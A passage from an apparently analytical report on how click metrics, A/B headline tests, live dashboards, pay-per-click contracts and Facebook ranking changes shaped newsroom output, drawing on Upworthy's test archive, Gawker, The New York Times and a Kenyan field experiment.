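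### A fault in the busiest months

Upworthy's tests were probably not properly randomized between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014. In a correction published in December 2024, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported that the problem may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 percent of the archive. The affected period includes November 2013, when Upworthy attracted 80 million unique viewers.

According to Matias, an outside researcher noticed that some arms had received far more impressions than others in the same test, which should rarely happen under random assignment. The team plotted the suspicious tests by date and found that they clustered in those months. Their best explanation is a fault in the cache, an outside service that stored copies of pages to handle bursts of traffic. Upworthy's software was still choosing packages at random, but the cache seems to have saved a page with one package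 and shown that copy to every visitor until it expired. The size of the imbalance also varied with the hour a test began, which fits a cache that expired on a schedule. The explanation is well supported but unconfirmed, because former engineers could not identify a change that would explain when the problem started or stopped.

If the guess is right, one headline might have gone to everyone who visited before lunch and another to everyone who visited after. Any difference between those two crowds would have shown up on the dashboard as a difference between headlines. The noise calculation above assumes that each visitor was assigned at random, so it understates the errors in these months. Editors at the height of Upworthy's influence were choosing winners from comparisons that could be badly wrong. The dashboard displayed the impressions for each arm, so editors could in principle have seen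 the imbalance at the time.

The fault matters less for research on the archive as a whole. Matias and the other archivists alerted seven research teams that had published causal findings from the data. The teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

### What won clicks

The largest studies of the archive are registered reports, meaning reviewers approved the hypotheses and methods before the researchers received the main data. Robertson and colleagues began with 22,743 tests and kept the 12,448 that compared at least two different headlines. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary and estimated how each kind affected clicks among headlines for the same story. Each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered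 it by 1.0 percent. These are relative changes, so a negative word would have lifted the average rate in their sample from 1.39 to about 1.42 percent.

Words associated with sadness increased clicks, while words associated with joy or fear reduced them. The researchers had expected both fear and anger to attract readers, but anger had no clear effect. They suggest that people may click on different things in private than they share in public, where anger and fear seem to play a larger role.

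Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines with the same article and picture. They looked for features that were more common in the winning headline, meaning the one with the higher click-through rate. Their estimates imply the following chances of winning for a headline with each feature when the other headline lacks it but is otherwise alike.

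| Feature found in only one headline | Chance that this headline wins |
|---|---|
| "I," "my" and similar words | 56 percent |
| "He," "she," "it" and similar words | 55 percent |
| Negative emotion words | 54 percent |
| "A" or "an" | 53 percent |
| "They," "their" and similar words | 52 percent |
| "We," "our" and similar words | 46 percent |

Longer headlines also did somewhat better. Positive words had no clear effect here, unlike in the study by Robertson and colleagues. Both teams found that negative words helped, so that result holds across their two methods. But they used the same archive, and readers of other sites may behave differently.

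Upworthy's writers also did not change one word at a time. In the pair with click rates of 0.92 and 0.21 percent, the more successful headline asked readers to imagine being raped at work and having the rapists, or at least a boss, try to silence them. The other asked people who support the troops to spare 12 minutes. Random assignment shows that the first headline as a whole caused more clicks, but attributing the difference to particular words requires relying heavily on a statistical model.

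The same pair of headlines shows why a preference for negative words is weak evidence of harm. The more negative headline also gave readers more information about what seems to be a serious story. For a site devoted to "stuff that matters," it may have been the better choice both for attracting clicks and for informing readers.

Withholding information is closer to what Upworthy's critics complained about. A "curiosity gap" headline leaves out something the reader wants to know, so the reader has to click to find out. Earlier experiments on such headlines had conflicting results. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) proposed that both too much and too little information put readers off. They scored headlines for concreteness on a scale up to 5, using published ratings of individual words ("tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62). To check the method, they had 176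 people rate a sample of headlines, and these ratings correlated reasonably well with the scores (0.61).

They then analyzed 8,977 tests. More concrete headlines attracted more clicks in tests where the headlines were vague on average, with a concreteness score below 2.58, and fewer clicks where the average was above 3.06. At the vague extreme, their model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91 percent for a relatively concrete headline and 0.86 percent for a vaguer one. At the concrete extreme, it predicts 1.06 percent for the more concrete headline and 1.17 percent for the vaguer one. Writers who followed the clicks would therefore have moved toward headlines that gave some information and withheld some, rather than toward ever vaguer ones.

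Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, examined a much wider range of cues, drawn from psychological research and the advice of industry professionals. These cues affected clicks overall, but not always in the direction that the research or advice suggested.

### What Upworthy published

In two respects, Upworthy's headlines did not resemble the winning headlines as closely as they should have if clicks had fully determined its style.

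In the Upworthy headlines that Robertson and colleagues analyzed, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones (2.83 percent of all words against 2.62 percent), although headlines with negative words got more clicks. Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, and its writers may have kept to that despite the click data, or they may not have noticed the pattern.

Upworthy became known for headlines that withheld information, but in 50.9 percent of the tests that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias analyzed, the headlines were on average so concrete that vaguer ones would have attracted more clicks. They were too vague in only 8.7 percent. The researchers caution that Upworthy's audience may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines.

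Both findings pool headlines from the whole period, so neither shows how the headlines changed over time. Upworthy's headlines could have become steadily more negative and still have contained more positive words than negative ones overall. The findings also describe the headlines Upworthy tested, only some of which it published.

Robertson and colleagues do report one change over time, a decline in clicks per impression. In their main model, a headline published one standard deviation later had about 27 percent lower odds of a click. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new. Changes in the page layout or audience might also have contributed. If novelty was the reason, the lessons writers drew from tests in early 2013 were losing their value by 2015. The decline also fits awkwardly with the definition of drift, in which the proxy metric holds steady or improves while the goal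 suffers. Upworthy's total audience grew rapidly in 2013, but its click-through rate, which editors used to choose headlines, fell over the period as a whole.

Ottaviani and colleagues simulated people in a social network who passed on headlines according to features that had attracted clicks at Upworthy, with and without A/B testing. In their preliminary results, testing made the headlines that spread more alike, because it favored features that succeeded early and neglected the rest. A newsroom's style could plausibly narrow in this way. But the simulation shows only that testing could have this effect, not that it did at Upworthy, because the simulated people all had identical tastes and the headlines were random combinations of features.

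Estimating P3 also requires a base policy, and Upworthy never had an observable one. The archive begins in January 2013, when the site was already testing its articles. There is no earlier period without tests for comparison, and no group of articles that editors exempted from testing.

Researchers could still use the archive to answer part of the question. It records when staff created each package and which one editors chose, and it includes 78,232 packages that were never tested. Researchers could track the wording of drafts, tested headlines and published winners week by week. If winners became more negative while drafts stayed the same, editors were relying more on clicks. If the drafts changed too, writers had learned what drew clicks. This would reveal drift only in headlines, because the archive contains little of the articles themselves and no measure of what readers learned from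 them.

### From test results to writing rules

Better evidence that tests changed how people wrote comes from other newsrooms. For *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (2019), Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed ten people in August and September 2018, nine from American news organizations and one from a company that supplied testing tools. Five of the organizations had formal testing systems. Most of the interviewees worked on audience growth or similar tasks, and Hagar and Diakopoulos call them "optimizers" to distinguish them from reporters and editors.

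The optimizers described general rules for headlines that they had drawn from tests, such as including numbers and striking quotations, naming important people, and starting explanatory headlines with "how" or "why." The rules did not conflict between newsrooms. Several interviewees were running fewer tests than before, partly because they thought they now knew the answers. One ran only tests that would help settle long-term questions, such as how straightforward a headline should be.

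One interviewee also used test results to train junior writers to find stronger angles "before they even start writing a story." This is the mechanism described in the previous section, in which selecting among options also changes which options are produced later. The effect need not be bad. The interviewee said the winning headlines at that newsroom were generally smart and had an interesting opinion.

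Data also gave optimizers more authority. One said that an optimizer normally has to defer to editors and writers, but can point to test results as an "objective third party" when they disagree. By this reasoning, if people click on puppies more than on babies, a story about both should have a picture of a puppy. The argument is hard to resist because the test results show what readers click on, and it leaves out whether clicks should decide the choice.

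Most interviewees disliked clickbait and saw it as a fashion that audiences had rejected. Only one described a conflict between testing and quality. Some reporters had admitted to that person that they wrote sensational headlines to win tests and gain a more prominent place on the site. In the previous section's terms, this is adversarial failure, because the reporters were using the metric for their own purposes.

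Ten interviews cannot show how common any of this was. The optimizers also had reason to think well of their own methods, and they were speaking more than three years after the last test in Upworthy's archive. The interviews do establish that test results led to general writing habits in several newsrooms, and that people there regarded this as one of the main benefits of testing.

These habits were not necessarily correct. To confirm an advantage as small as 54 to 46, an analyst would need nearly 1,000 pairs in which only one headline had the feature. Only one headline had negative words in about 31 percent of the pairs that Gligorić and colleagues studied, so an analyst testing that feature would need more than 3,000 pairs in all. Upworthy ran about 1,200 tests a month and could have collected that many pairs in under three months. A newsroom that ran five tests a day, with one pair in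 each, would have needed about 21 months. Hagar and Diakopoulos found that some smaller sites had given up testing because they could not get meaningful results.

Rules can also stop working over time. In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) point out that an experiment measures an effect at a particular time, and they used Upworthy's archive to compare ways of predicting the effect at a later date. Predictions based on the change in another comparison, repeated at both dates, tracked the true effects more closely than predictions based on the change in a single option's click rate. A newsroom that stops testing once it has its rules lacks these repeated comparisons and may not notice when readers tire of a formula.

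### Small effects and the editor's final say

One objection to blaming the tests is that the effects of wording were too small to matter. Gligorić and colleagues could predict the winner of a pair of headlines from wording only 54 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Some of the misses must be due to noise in the tests, but even for the pairs with the largest gaps in click-through rate, accuracy reached only 58 percent. *Reading dies in complexity* finds that simpler headlines attracted more clicks at Upworthy, but the correlation was only 0.022.

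The objection is right for a single round of testing. In the headline pairs studied by Gligorić and colleagues, picking the headline with more clicks each time would have raised the share with negative words by only about 1.4 percentage points, compared with picking at random. But small effects can accumulate if writers imitate the winners. Suppose that 20 percent of headlines contain a negative word, that such a headline beats one without a negative word 54.5 percent of the time, and that each new batch of headlines copies the winners of the last. The share would be 38 percent after ten rounds and 60 percent after twenty.

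No newsroom copies its winning headlines so faithfully. Writers have other habits and aims, and at Upworthy positive words remained more common than negative ones over the period as a whole. The example shows that a weak preference among readers could transform a newsroom's style, but only if writers keep following it. Whether drift occurred therefore depends on how strongly writers responded to the results, not just on the size of the effect in each test, and nobody has measured that response at Upworthy.

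The other objection is that people made the decisions, not the tests. Upworthy's editors wrote or approved every package and could reject the winner. In most of the newsrooms that Hagar and Diakopoulos studied, editorial staff also decided whether to use a result, and they could veto any headline they considered inaccurate or untrue to the point of the story. This did protect against false headlines.

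It gave less protection against a change of emphasis. Five headlines can all be accurate while one makes a story about a new law sound like a personal feud. The interviewees treated every version in a test as a valid account of the story, and Hagar and Diakopoulos found no concern about which kinds of framing the tests might favor over time. In two newsrooms the software automatically published the winning headline, and staff reasoned that whoever wrote the options had already exercised editorial judgment. But if earlier test results had shaped those options, that judgment was no longer independent of the clicks.

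How much editors' final say mattered at Upworthy depends on how often they passed over the package that led the test. The archive marks the package they chose and gives the clicks for all the others, so these cases could be counted. Editors also had more freedom than it appeared from the dashboard. In an average test, a lead of only 10 or 15 percent could easily have been luck, so an editor who chose a more informative headline instead would often have lost few clicks or none.

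## Live dashboards and editors' judgment

Upworthy's tests helped its editors word headlines. Editors at most news sites also decide, many times a day, where to put a story on the homepage and when to take it down. From 2009, they could consult a live count of readers on Chartbeat's dashboard as they made these decisions.

### How the loop closes

Seconds after a story goes online, the dashboard shows how many people have it open. An editor may move the story up the page if the number is high, or move it down or replace it if the number is low. More visitors notice a story near the top, so moving it up raises its number and makes the editor's decision look right.

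A story's traffic on the dashboard depends partly on where the editor placed it. Suppose 10,000 people an hour see the top position and 3,000 see the sixth. If 2 percent open the top story and 4 percent open the sixth, the top story gets 200 readers an hour and the sixth gets 120. An editor who compares only the totals will keep the less attractive story at the top. An A/B test avoids this mistake by comparing click-through rates.

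The strength of the loop depends on two quantities. Let p be the number of places an editor moves a story up for every 100 extra readers, and q the number of extra readers, in hundreds, that each place adds to the next reading. A chance surplus of 100 readers then produces a surplus of 100 × g in the next reading, where g = p × q, then 100 × g², and so on. If g is below 1, these surpluses add up to

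100 / (1 − g).

With g = 0.5 the total is 200, and with g = 0.9 it is 1,000. If g is 1 or more, a story can reach the top of the page by luck alone. g gets that high only if editors respond strongly to the count and a story's position has a large and lasting effect on its readership.

Live counts for single articles also changed the economics of a newspaper. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) point out in *News Consumption in the Digital Age* that print publishers sold their stories as a bundle, so entertaining items could help pay for investigations. Online, a publisher can see what each article earns and has less incentive to keep subsidizing investigations.

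### What Chartbeat showed, and why

Petre observed Chartbeat's offices from August 2013 to January 2014 and interviewed 16 employees. In return for access, the company could review the quotations and anecdotes she planned to use. It removed two of the 29 and trimmed three.

Chartbeat was then launching a new version of its dashboard for publishers. The best-known feature was a dial, like a speedometer, that showed the number of "concurrent visitors," the people on the site at that second. The top left corner showed engaged time and "recirculation," the share of visitors who went on to a second page. Below these, the dashboard divided readers into new, returning and loyal visitors. Employees presented these other measures, unlike pageviews, as a way to reward serious journalism.

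Chartbeat deliberately designed its dashboard to give no advice on what to publish or where to put it. Its staff had learned that editors resent software meant to do their job. A competitor, Visual Revenue, sold software that recommended where to place stories. In 2013 Derek Brown, digital editor of the British tabloid The Sun, told a conference that this software had recommended putting a story about the singer Katy Perry above the election of a new pope, and that a person had to overrule it. Chartbeat's staff repeated the anecdote so often that Petre came to consider it company folklore.

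Leaving recommendations out of the dashboard protected editors' authority, but it may also have made the numbers' influence harder to notice. An editor who moves a story about the pope down the page after seeing a dial fall may regard the decision as entirely his or her own, whereas an editor following a program's recommendation would know where the idea came from.

Chartbeat also considered how its figures made people feel. Employees reassured clients about weak numbers and looked for ways to help newsrooms celebrate good ones. Each client paid for a maximum number of concurrent visitors, and when a site passed its limit, the dial stopped there. This made the dial less informative but more appealing to one client, whose limit was 2,000. She told the company that when the dial stood at 1,999, the staff liked to imagine the true figure was 2,450 or 5,150. Her newsroom had briefly considered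 a rival service and then returned to Chartbeat.

Petre compares engaged time and visitor loyalty to vegetables, and the dial showing concurrent visitors to candy. *The Experience of Working at Gawker*, a chapter of Petre's study for the Tow Center, reports that Gawker Media staff mostly watched concurrent visitors, looking for early signs that a post would take off, and that almost nobody mentioned engaged time.

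This partly supports the premise that nobody aimed at the result (P4). Most of the Chartbeat employees Petre met seemed to sincerely believe that their measures rewarded good journalism. But Chartbeat also had to keep its customers, and many of them came for the dial, its closest measure to an ordinary traffic count.

### Gawker's board and its pay

Gawker Media rewarded traffic before Chartbeat existed. MediaShift (2008) describes a system from 2005 under which writers lost their monthly bonus if their traffic fell, and a later rate per pageview, which Nick Denton cut by a third in 2008. Digiday's *Pageview Journalism Gets a Reset* reports that the company gave up pageviews as its main measure in 2010 because they were too easy to inflate and because editors were resorting to picture galleries and clickbait headlines. Gawker replaced pageviews with another proxy, unique visitors.

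By the time of Petre's research, a screen above the reception desk, called the Big Board, displayed the most popular posts across the company's sites, using live Chartbeat data. A second display ranked writers by the unique visitors they had attracted over the past 30 days, with green arrows for those who were rising and red arrows for those who were falling. Each site had a monthly growth target and received a bonus for exceeding it. Writers who wanted a raise had to show that their own traffic had grown roughly in proportion and stay under the $20 limit on salary per thousand visitors.

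In 30 interviews at six of the company's eight main sites, Petre found that writers returned to subjects that had worked before, such as unhinged letters, cute children and friendships between animals of different species. They also posted as often as they could, because hits were hard to predict. One writer compared this to buying lottery tickets and said that posting so often left no time for longer, slower reporting. If, for illustration, each post had a 2 percent chance of becoming a hit, ten posts would have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one, and 40 posts would have a 55 percent chance. A reported feature that took as long to produce as ten posts would need an 18 percent chance of becoming a hit to compete with them.

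The company found it difficult to add a second goal. Managers wanted writers to talk with readers, so they told them to join the comments on at least 80 percent of their posts. Some writers told Petre that they could meet the target with replies such as "great point!" Writing better replies would have left them less time to write posts, which would have reduced their traffic.

In late 2014 Denton wrote that chasing traffic had lowered the quality of the company's work, partly through "viral stories that we would rather mock." Soon afterward Denton announced that the traffic chart would come down from the newsroom wall and that a small group of senior editors would decide bonuses. The owner's admission that the site had fallen below its own standards is good evidence for P3, although Petre warns that Denton had earlier promised to care less about traffic and had not changed the incentives.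 P1 is harder to establish, because Gawker had always openly wanted traffic.

Many of the writers did not feel controlled. Some had turned down jobs at older publications, or had left for one and come back, because Gawker let them write what they liked. But their prospects depended on how many people read their work.

### Restricted figures at The New York Times

Petre could not observe the Times newsroom, so her account relies on 23 interviews with 20 staff members between 2011 and 2015. Editors could open Chartbeat, but most reporters could not. Nobody had to use the figures, and they had little influence on editorial decisions except in blogs and interactive features.

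One reporter feared that a newspaper guided by popularity would end up writing a lot about Angelina Jolie. Petre thinks a stronger motive for the restriction was fear that reporters would misread the figures or use them to challenge their editors. Reporters already cited the public list of most-emailed stories when they wanted their stories on the homepage. One editor found this irritating, but editors also praised reporters whose stories reached the top of the list.

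When editors did use metrics, they had often already decided what to do. One editor assigned two reporters to cover a World Series game for the printed paper and a third to cover it for the baseball blog. The third was unhappy, so the editor asked an analyst for figures showing that the blog would reach more people. "If I need to prove a point, I go there," an editor told Petre.

The Times kept traffic figures from its reporters but still judged them by a numerical proxy, which rewarded print over the website. One editor recalled that when she was a reporter working entirely online, her annual review mentioned only the number of her stories on the front page of the printed paper.

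The restrictions did not last. In the fall of 2014 the Times set up an audience team of 23 people inside the newsroom. By 2018 its editors wanted the paper to be "data informed rather than data driven" and pageviews did not dictate coverage, according to the Times analytics manager Zhang (2018) in *Metrics Are Everywhere in Media. Here's How They Help*.

### One tool, several newsrooms

Gawker and the Times both used Chartbeat, so the tool alone cannot have been enough to make a newsroom chase traffic. Gawker's earlier pay schemes show that the tool was not necessary either. Together, these facts seriously weaken the simple claim that dashboards caused the drift.

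But the comparison does not show that live figures are harmless. The Times used the most basic version of the dashboard until shortly before Petre's study ended, and kept it from most reporters. The two newsrooms may have differed only because most Times reporters did not see the figures. The Times also had a famous name and a controlling family that protected the newsroom from commercial pressure, which could explain why it both restricted the figures and resisted their influence.

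Christin (2014), in *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing*, compared six online publications in the United States and France, spending over 400 hours in them and interviewing about 100 writers and editors. Live analytics had become central to daily work at all six, and editors used the figures to arrange the homepage and rewrite headlines. Some writers treated traffic as a game they wanted to win, while others resisted pressure from their editors, for instance by writing one clickbait piece in every five to bring their figures back up.

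Many writers told Christin that they did not care about pageviews, but then almost always checked whether they were in the top ten. The conflict was sharpest at publications with high ambitions and shaky finances. It was also more striking in France, where market forces had been weaker but writers still cared about pageviews. In *Popularity-driven Metrics*, Dodds, de Vreese and colleagues (2023) found journalists in Chile covering subjects they did not consider newsworthy because they expected those subjects to do well with the audience.

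Christin concludes that there are several "cultures of the click." But researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined about 40 million English-language headlines from two decades and found that they had grown longer and more negative whatever the quality of the outlet, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. Cheaper production, a general change in style or stronger competition might explain this, so dashboards are not necessarily the cause. Still, the finding suggests that a newsroom's own culture offers only limited protection against such changes.

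### Do clicks move stories?

*On Metrics-Driven Homepages* (Zamith, 2016) notes that most research on newsroom metrics has relied on what journalists say in interviews and surveys. Few studies have checked whether the news itself changed. Those that have looked at homepages suggest that editors respond to clicks.

*Audience Clicks and News Placement* (Lee, Lewis and Powers, 2014) tracked clicks and story positions over time on the sites of three American newspapers. Clicks predicted where a story would appear later, and the relationship grew stronger as the day went on. Bright and Nicholls (2014) found that editors were less likely to remove most-read articles from the homepage. The effect was about the same for hard news, such as politics, and soft news, such as entertainment, but larger at "quality" publications than at popular ones. According to Capozza and colleagues, Sen and Yildirim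 found that a large Indian newspaper was more likely to follow up on stories that initially attracted more clicks.

Changes in the news could also explain these results. When an event becomes more serious during the day, more readers click on the story and a good editor gives it more space, with or without a dashboard. Measuring clicks before placement does not rule this out, because readers may react faster than editors.

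In an experiment reported in *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, Lamot and Van Aelst (2019) asked 136 political journalists in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium to imagine running their outlet's website and to rank five invented headlines by prominence. They varied one headline, which was about either youth unemployment (hard news) or a popular television show (soft news) and was either good or bad news. Some journalists also saw an imitation Chartbeat display that showed this story's readership rising or falling, while a control group saw no figures. In the average rankings below, 5 is the most prominent position and 1 the least.

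| Version of the headline | Falling readership | No figures | Rising readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| Television show | 1.38 | 1.64 | 2.52 |
| Bad news | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.48 |
| Good news | 2.42 | 2.31 | 2.46 |

Across all versions, the difference between rising and falling readership changed a story's ranking by about half a place. The change was more than a full place for the story about the television show, but there was hardly any for the one about unemployment. Whether a story was hard or soft news affected its ranking about five times as much as the audience figures did. The figures seemed to affect the ranking of bad news more than good news, but that difference could easily have been chance. Experienced journalists were no less influenced by the figures than beginners.

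The experiment is too small to show that dashboards affect entertainment but not serious news. It used one story of each kind, and the difference between them was barely statistically significant. It was not significant when the researchers also took the journalists' experience and exposure to metrics into account. The Belgian participants were also mostly reporters making a single imaginary choice, with no traffic target to meet. Bright and Nicholls, who studied real homepages, found no such difference between entertainment and serious news.

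The other half of the loop, the effect of placement on readership, seems weaker than one might expect. Lee and colleagues found no overall effect of a story's position on its later clicks. Trilling, Dubèl and colleagues (2024) used much finer data, covering 12.1 million views of 17,982 articles at five Dutch regional newspapers, recorded minute by minute for 13 weeks. Promoting an article increased its views, but the effect soon faded, which contradicted the idea that views keep attracting more views. In the model above, q is positive but short-lived, so g is probably well below 1. A story that gets a lucky start may briefly gain readers, but it is unlikely to reach the top and stay there as a result.

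The loop could still affect the news more slowly. An editor who has watched local politics fall down the page for a year may stop assigning it, and neither a minute-by-minute log nor a single ranking task would detect that. None of these studies randomly assigned which newsrooms got dashboards.

### The same figures with different pay

*Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that varied how writers were paid while letting all of them see their articles' view counts. It took place at a Kenyan news site that wanted to provide high-quality local news and encourage civic engagement but depended on advertising. For five months from September 2017, 72 randomly chosen freelance writers kept their flat fee of 100 shillings, a little under a dollar, for each published article. Another 74 were paid by pageviews. They earned nothing for an article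 with fewer than 400 views and needed about 800 to match the flat fee. The editors who approved the articles did not know which contract each writer had.

Compared with the flat-fee writers, those paid by the click changed their work considerably.

| Outcome | Effect of pay per click |
|---|---|
| Views per article | Tripled |
| Total daily views per writer | +107 percent |
| Articles published | −74 percent |
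| Share of work on politics | +33 percentage points |
| Share of work on local news | −19 percentage points |
| Positive words in headlines | −17 percent |

The articles themselves also became more negative. Because both groups had the same figures, the pay must have caused the difference.

This trial comes closer than Gawker or the Times to establishing the first three premises in a single organization. The site had a stated goal, and the flat-fee group shows roughly what its writers would have produced without click pay. This base policy is missing for Upworthy. Local news, a central part of the goal, declined under click pay. The move to politics is harder to judge. The trial ran during a disputed presidential election, and the site also wanted to encourage political participation, so some of the extra political stories may have served its purpose. The writers also chose their subjects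 freely and were only lightly edited, so a newsroom whose editors assign stories would probably change less.

The Kenyan writers published much less, while Gawker's writers published as much as they could, probably because their pay formulas differed. In Kenya, an unpopular article earned nothing, so writers had reason to write only articles likely to be popular. At Gawker, every visitor counted toward a writer's total, so even a weak post helped a little. How managers use a metric can therefore affect whether writers publish more or less.

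Other experiments find that paying people to attract attention changes how they write. *How digital media markets amplify news sentiment* (Berger, 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned journalists to flat pay or pay per click. Capozza and colleagues report that the German journalists who took part wrote more negative and emotional headlines when they had a financial incentive to attract attention. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026), freelance professionals with similar incentives conveyed less information about scientific findings but made no more factual errors, so an editor who checked only for accuracy would have missed the change.

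Some publishers have recently gone further than Gawker. *Confusion and anger as publisher moves journalists to pay-per-click contracts* (Waugh, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Valnet, a Canadian company, began paying about 30 freelance writers at its video game site The Gamer only by traffic. Those who publish their own articles receive $8 per thousand clicks, so they need 375,000 clicks to earn $3,000. Gawker writers, by contrast, received a salary even in a bad month. Valnet also stops counting clicks after 15 days, which penalizes writers of guides that players may use for years.

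### "Clean" and "dirty" uses

Few journalists deliberately made traffic the purpose of their work. In *"Traffic whoring" or simply optimizing?*, Petre (2022) describes how journalists separated "clean" uses of metrics, which they felt left their integrity intact, from "dirty" ones. In January 2012, Gawker.com editor A. J. Daulerio assigned a different writer each day for two weeks to publish whatever would attract the most visitors. He called this duty "traffic whoring." Petre suggests that naming the work and confining it to one person at a time protected everyone else from its taint.

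At the Times, most of the people Petre interviewed accepted metrics for "packaging" and promotion but not for choosing subjects. Two reporters disagreed about placement, the decision for which editors most often consult a live dashboard. One, whom Petre calls Cynthia, said that popular opinion should not govern how prominently the paper displayed a story. The other, Amy, considered it uncontroversial to use metrics for the layout of the website, including where to put a story so that people would notice it.

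This uncertainty makes it easier for metrics to spread. An editor may first use them to decide when to publish a story, then to choose its picture, headline and position on the page, and then to decide whether to order a follow-up. Each decision can seem to be only about presentation. Eventually the homepage may largely follow clicks, even though nobody chose a subject to get them. Petre argues that the line between content and presentation was never sound, because the way a newspaper arranges and distributes its stories also affects what the public learns.

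Journalists also took reassurance from the numbers. One Gawker editor, who hated the site's commenters, saved pictures of the dashboard on good days, including one when the site passed 9,000 concurrent visitors, as a reminder of being good at the job. The editor was treating a measure of the audience as a measure of their own ability, which is close to the surrogation and value capture described earlier. The interviews cannot show how often people's values changed, because Gawker attracted competitive people, some of whom may have loved winning before they saw a leaderboard.

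### The case for showing journalists the numbers

Many journalists think the greater danger is not knowing what readers do. Chris Moran, then the Guardian's digital audience editor, asked why journalists should prefer their own usually wrong assumptions to the truth about their readers, and whether they were so afraid that numbers would make them abandon their principles. American Journalism Review's *Why The Verge Declines To Share Detailed Metrics With Reporters* (2014) quotes him in its report on the technology site, which kept most figures from its staff.

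Evidence from the Times gives some support to Moran's view. According to a member of the team behind its Innovation Report, reporters tended to believe that the number of people who read their stories roughly matched the paper's circulation. One reporter wanted to know at which paragraph readers gave up, which no one could learn from the print edition. Editors also learned to publish stories about East Asia at 9 p.m. New York time, when it was morning in Asia. This brought the same reporting to more people, so it is hard to see how it could have harmed the paper's mission.

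Traffic figures also include readers who never write in. A Gawker writer facing a stream of abuse in the comments saw a large audience as evidence that the abusers were a small minority. Print-era journalists had dismissed letters because the people who sent them were not typical readers, an objection that doesn't apply to a count of all readers.

Secrecy was hard to maintain. Reporters at The Verge got hold of Chartbeat logins, and editors had to keep resetting access. Its editor, Nilay Patel, compared the situation to a black market. At the Times, some reporters looked at the figures over a web producer's shoulder or kept accounts from earlier jobs. The Innovation Report team argued that reporters who found figures this way, without training, were more likely to misread them.

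The Kenyan trial suggests a compromise in which a newsroom could give reporters full access to their pageviews but keep pageviews out of decisions about pay. Writers on the flat fee could also see their pageviews, and the large changes came when the site began to base pay on them. The trial had no group that couldn't see pageviews, so it cannot show that seeing them is harmless. But the compromise would avoid the influence for which the experimental evidence is strongest.

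## Facebook's ranking changes and the publishers that depended on them

In the 2010s, many publishers drew so much of their audience from Facebook's News Feed that a new ranking formula could change which stories were worth publishing, even if the newsroom's own rules stayed the same. A newsroom that kept pageviews out of its pay decisions still couldn't choose how Facebook ranked posts.

### A proxy built on another proxy

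When someone opens Facebook, the software gathers new posts from that person's friends, groups and the Pages they follow (accounts through which organizations post). It then uses thousands of signals to predict which posts the person will find most interesting, according to Meta, Facebook's parent company. Nobody can measure interest directly, so Facebook has counted clicks, comments, shares and similar responses. Its ranking is therefore a proxy for the company's mixed goal of showing people posts they value and selling their attention to advertisers.

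Publishers who lived on this traffic optimized for the ranking, so their proxy rested on Facebook's. Suppose that a post's ranking score has a correlation of 0.5 with how worthwhile users find it, and that this has a correlation of 0.5 with how well the post informs the public (both figures are invented). If all three follow bell curves, and the score is related to informing the public only through what users find worthwhile, the correlation between score and public value is

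0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Picking the post with the highest ranking score out of five would then raise public value by 1.16 × 0.25 = 0.29 standard deviations, half the gain that the editor in the earlier headline example achieved by judgment.

Publishers' dependence on Facebook makes changes in their work easier to study. Facebook announced many of its ranking changes, which affected many publishers at about the same time, while the publishers' stated goals stayed the same. Researchers can look for changes in what publishers produced around the dates of the ranking changes.

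### Upworthy's fall after December 2013

In the summer of 2013, the News Feed favored stories with many likes and comments, and it moved older stories back to the top when people kept responding to them. *Isomorphism through algorithms*, by Caplan and boyd, describes how Upworthy, BuzzFeed and Elite Daily prospered under this ranking with emotional headlines and easily shared material. Facebook's referrals to media sites nearly tripled in a year, and BuzzFeed reported an 855 percent increase.

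That December, Facebook announced that it would show "high quality" articles more prominently and meme photos less. Kacholia and Ji (2013), in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About*, cited surveys in which people on average preferred links to good articles about current events, sports or shared interests. They did not define quality, but said Facebook was paying closer attention to how often people clicked on articles on their phones.

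Upworthy's monthly visitors had just peaked at 87 million, according to company figures in NPR's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever*. The number fell to 68 million in December, 49 million in January and about 20 million by November 2014.

Between November and January, traffic fell by 51 percent at Upworthy and 47 percent at Elite Daily, according to comScore figures in Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal*. Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* argued that Facebook was responsible. The timing fit, and similar sites such as Elite Daily and Distractify had also peaked in November. A comScore executive doubted that the time of year could explain drops of 30 percent.

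Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley replied that November had been a "huge crazy spike." An article on HuffPost attributed the spike to two exceptionally popular posts and argued that other viral sites had not suffered. It reported that Distractify grew in December and that ViralNova barely changed, but Business Insider reported declines at both. Koechley also told Business Insider that Upworthy had used its good fortune to become more selective, running fewer stories that were uplifting but had nothing to do with matters such as income inequality or racial injustice. If so, Upworthy gave up some of its traffic to serve its stated goal better, which is the opposite of the drift toward engagement metrics that this report describes.

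A lucky November can explain a weaker December and January, but not why the audience a year later was less than half of January's. By then Facebook had also acted against clickbait, and visitors to Upworthy's own pages were clicking less often on the headlines it tested. Facebook's ranking probably caused some of the decline, but how much is unknown. However, according to comScore, Facebook's share of Upworthy's traffic stayed about the same in January. If only Facebook had sent fewer people, its share should have fallen.

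The most useful evidence would be the number of times Facebook showed Upworthy's posts. Fewer showings would suggest that the ranking was responsible, while fewer clicks per showing would suggest that readers had tired of the style. These figures would not fully separate the two causes, because Facebook considered clicks when deciding how widely to show a post.

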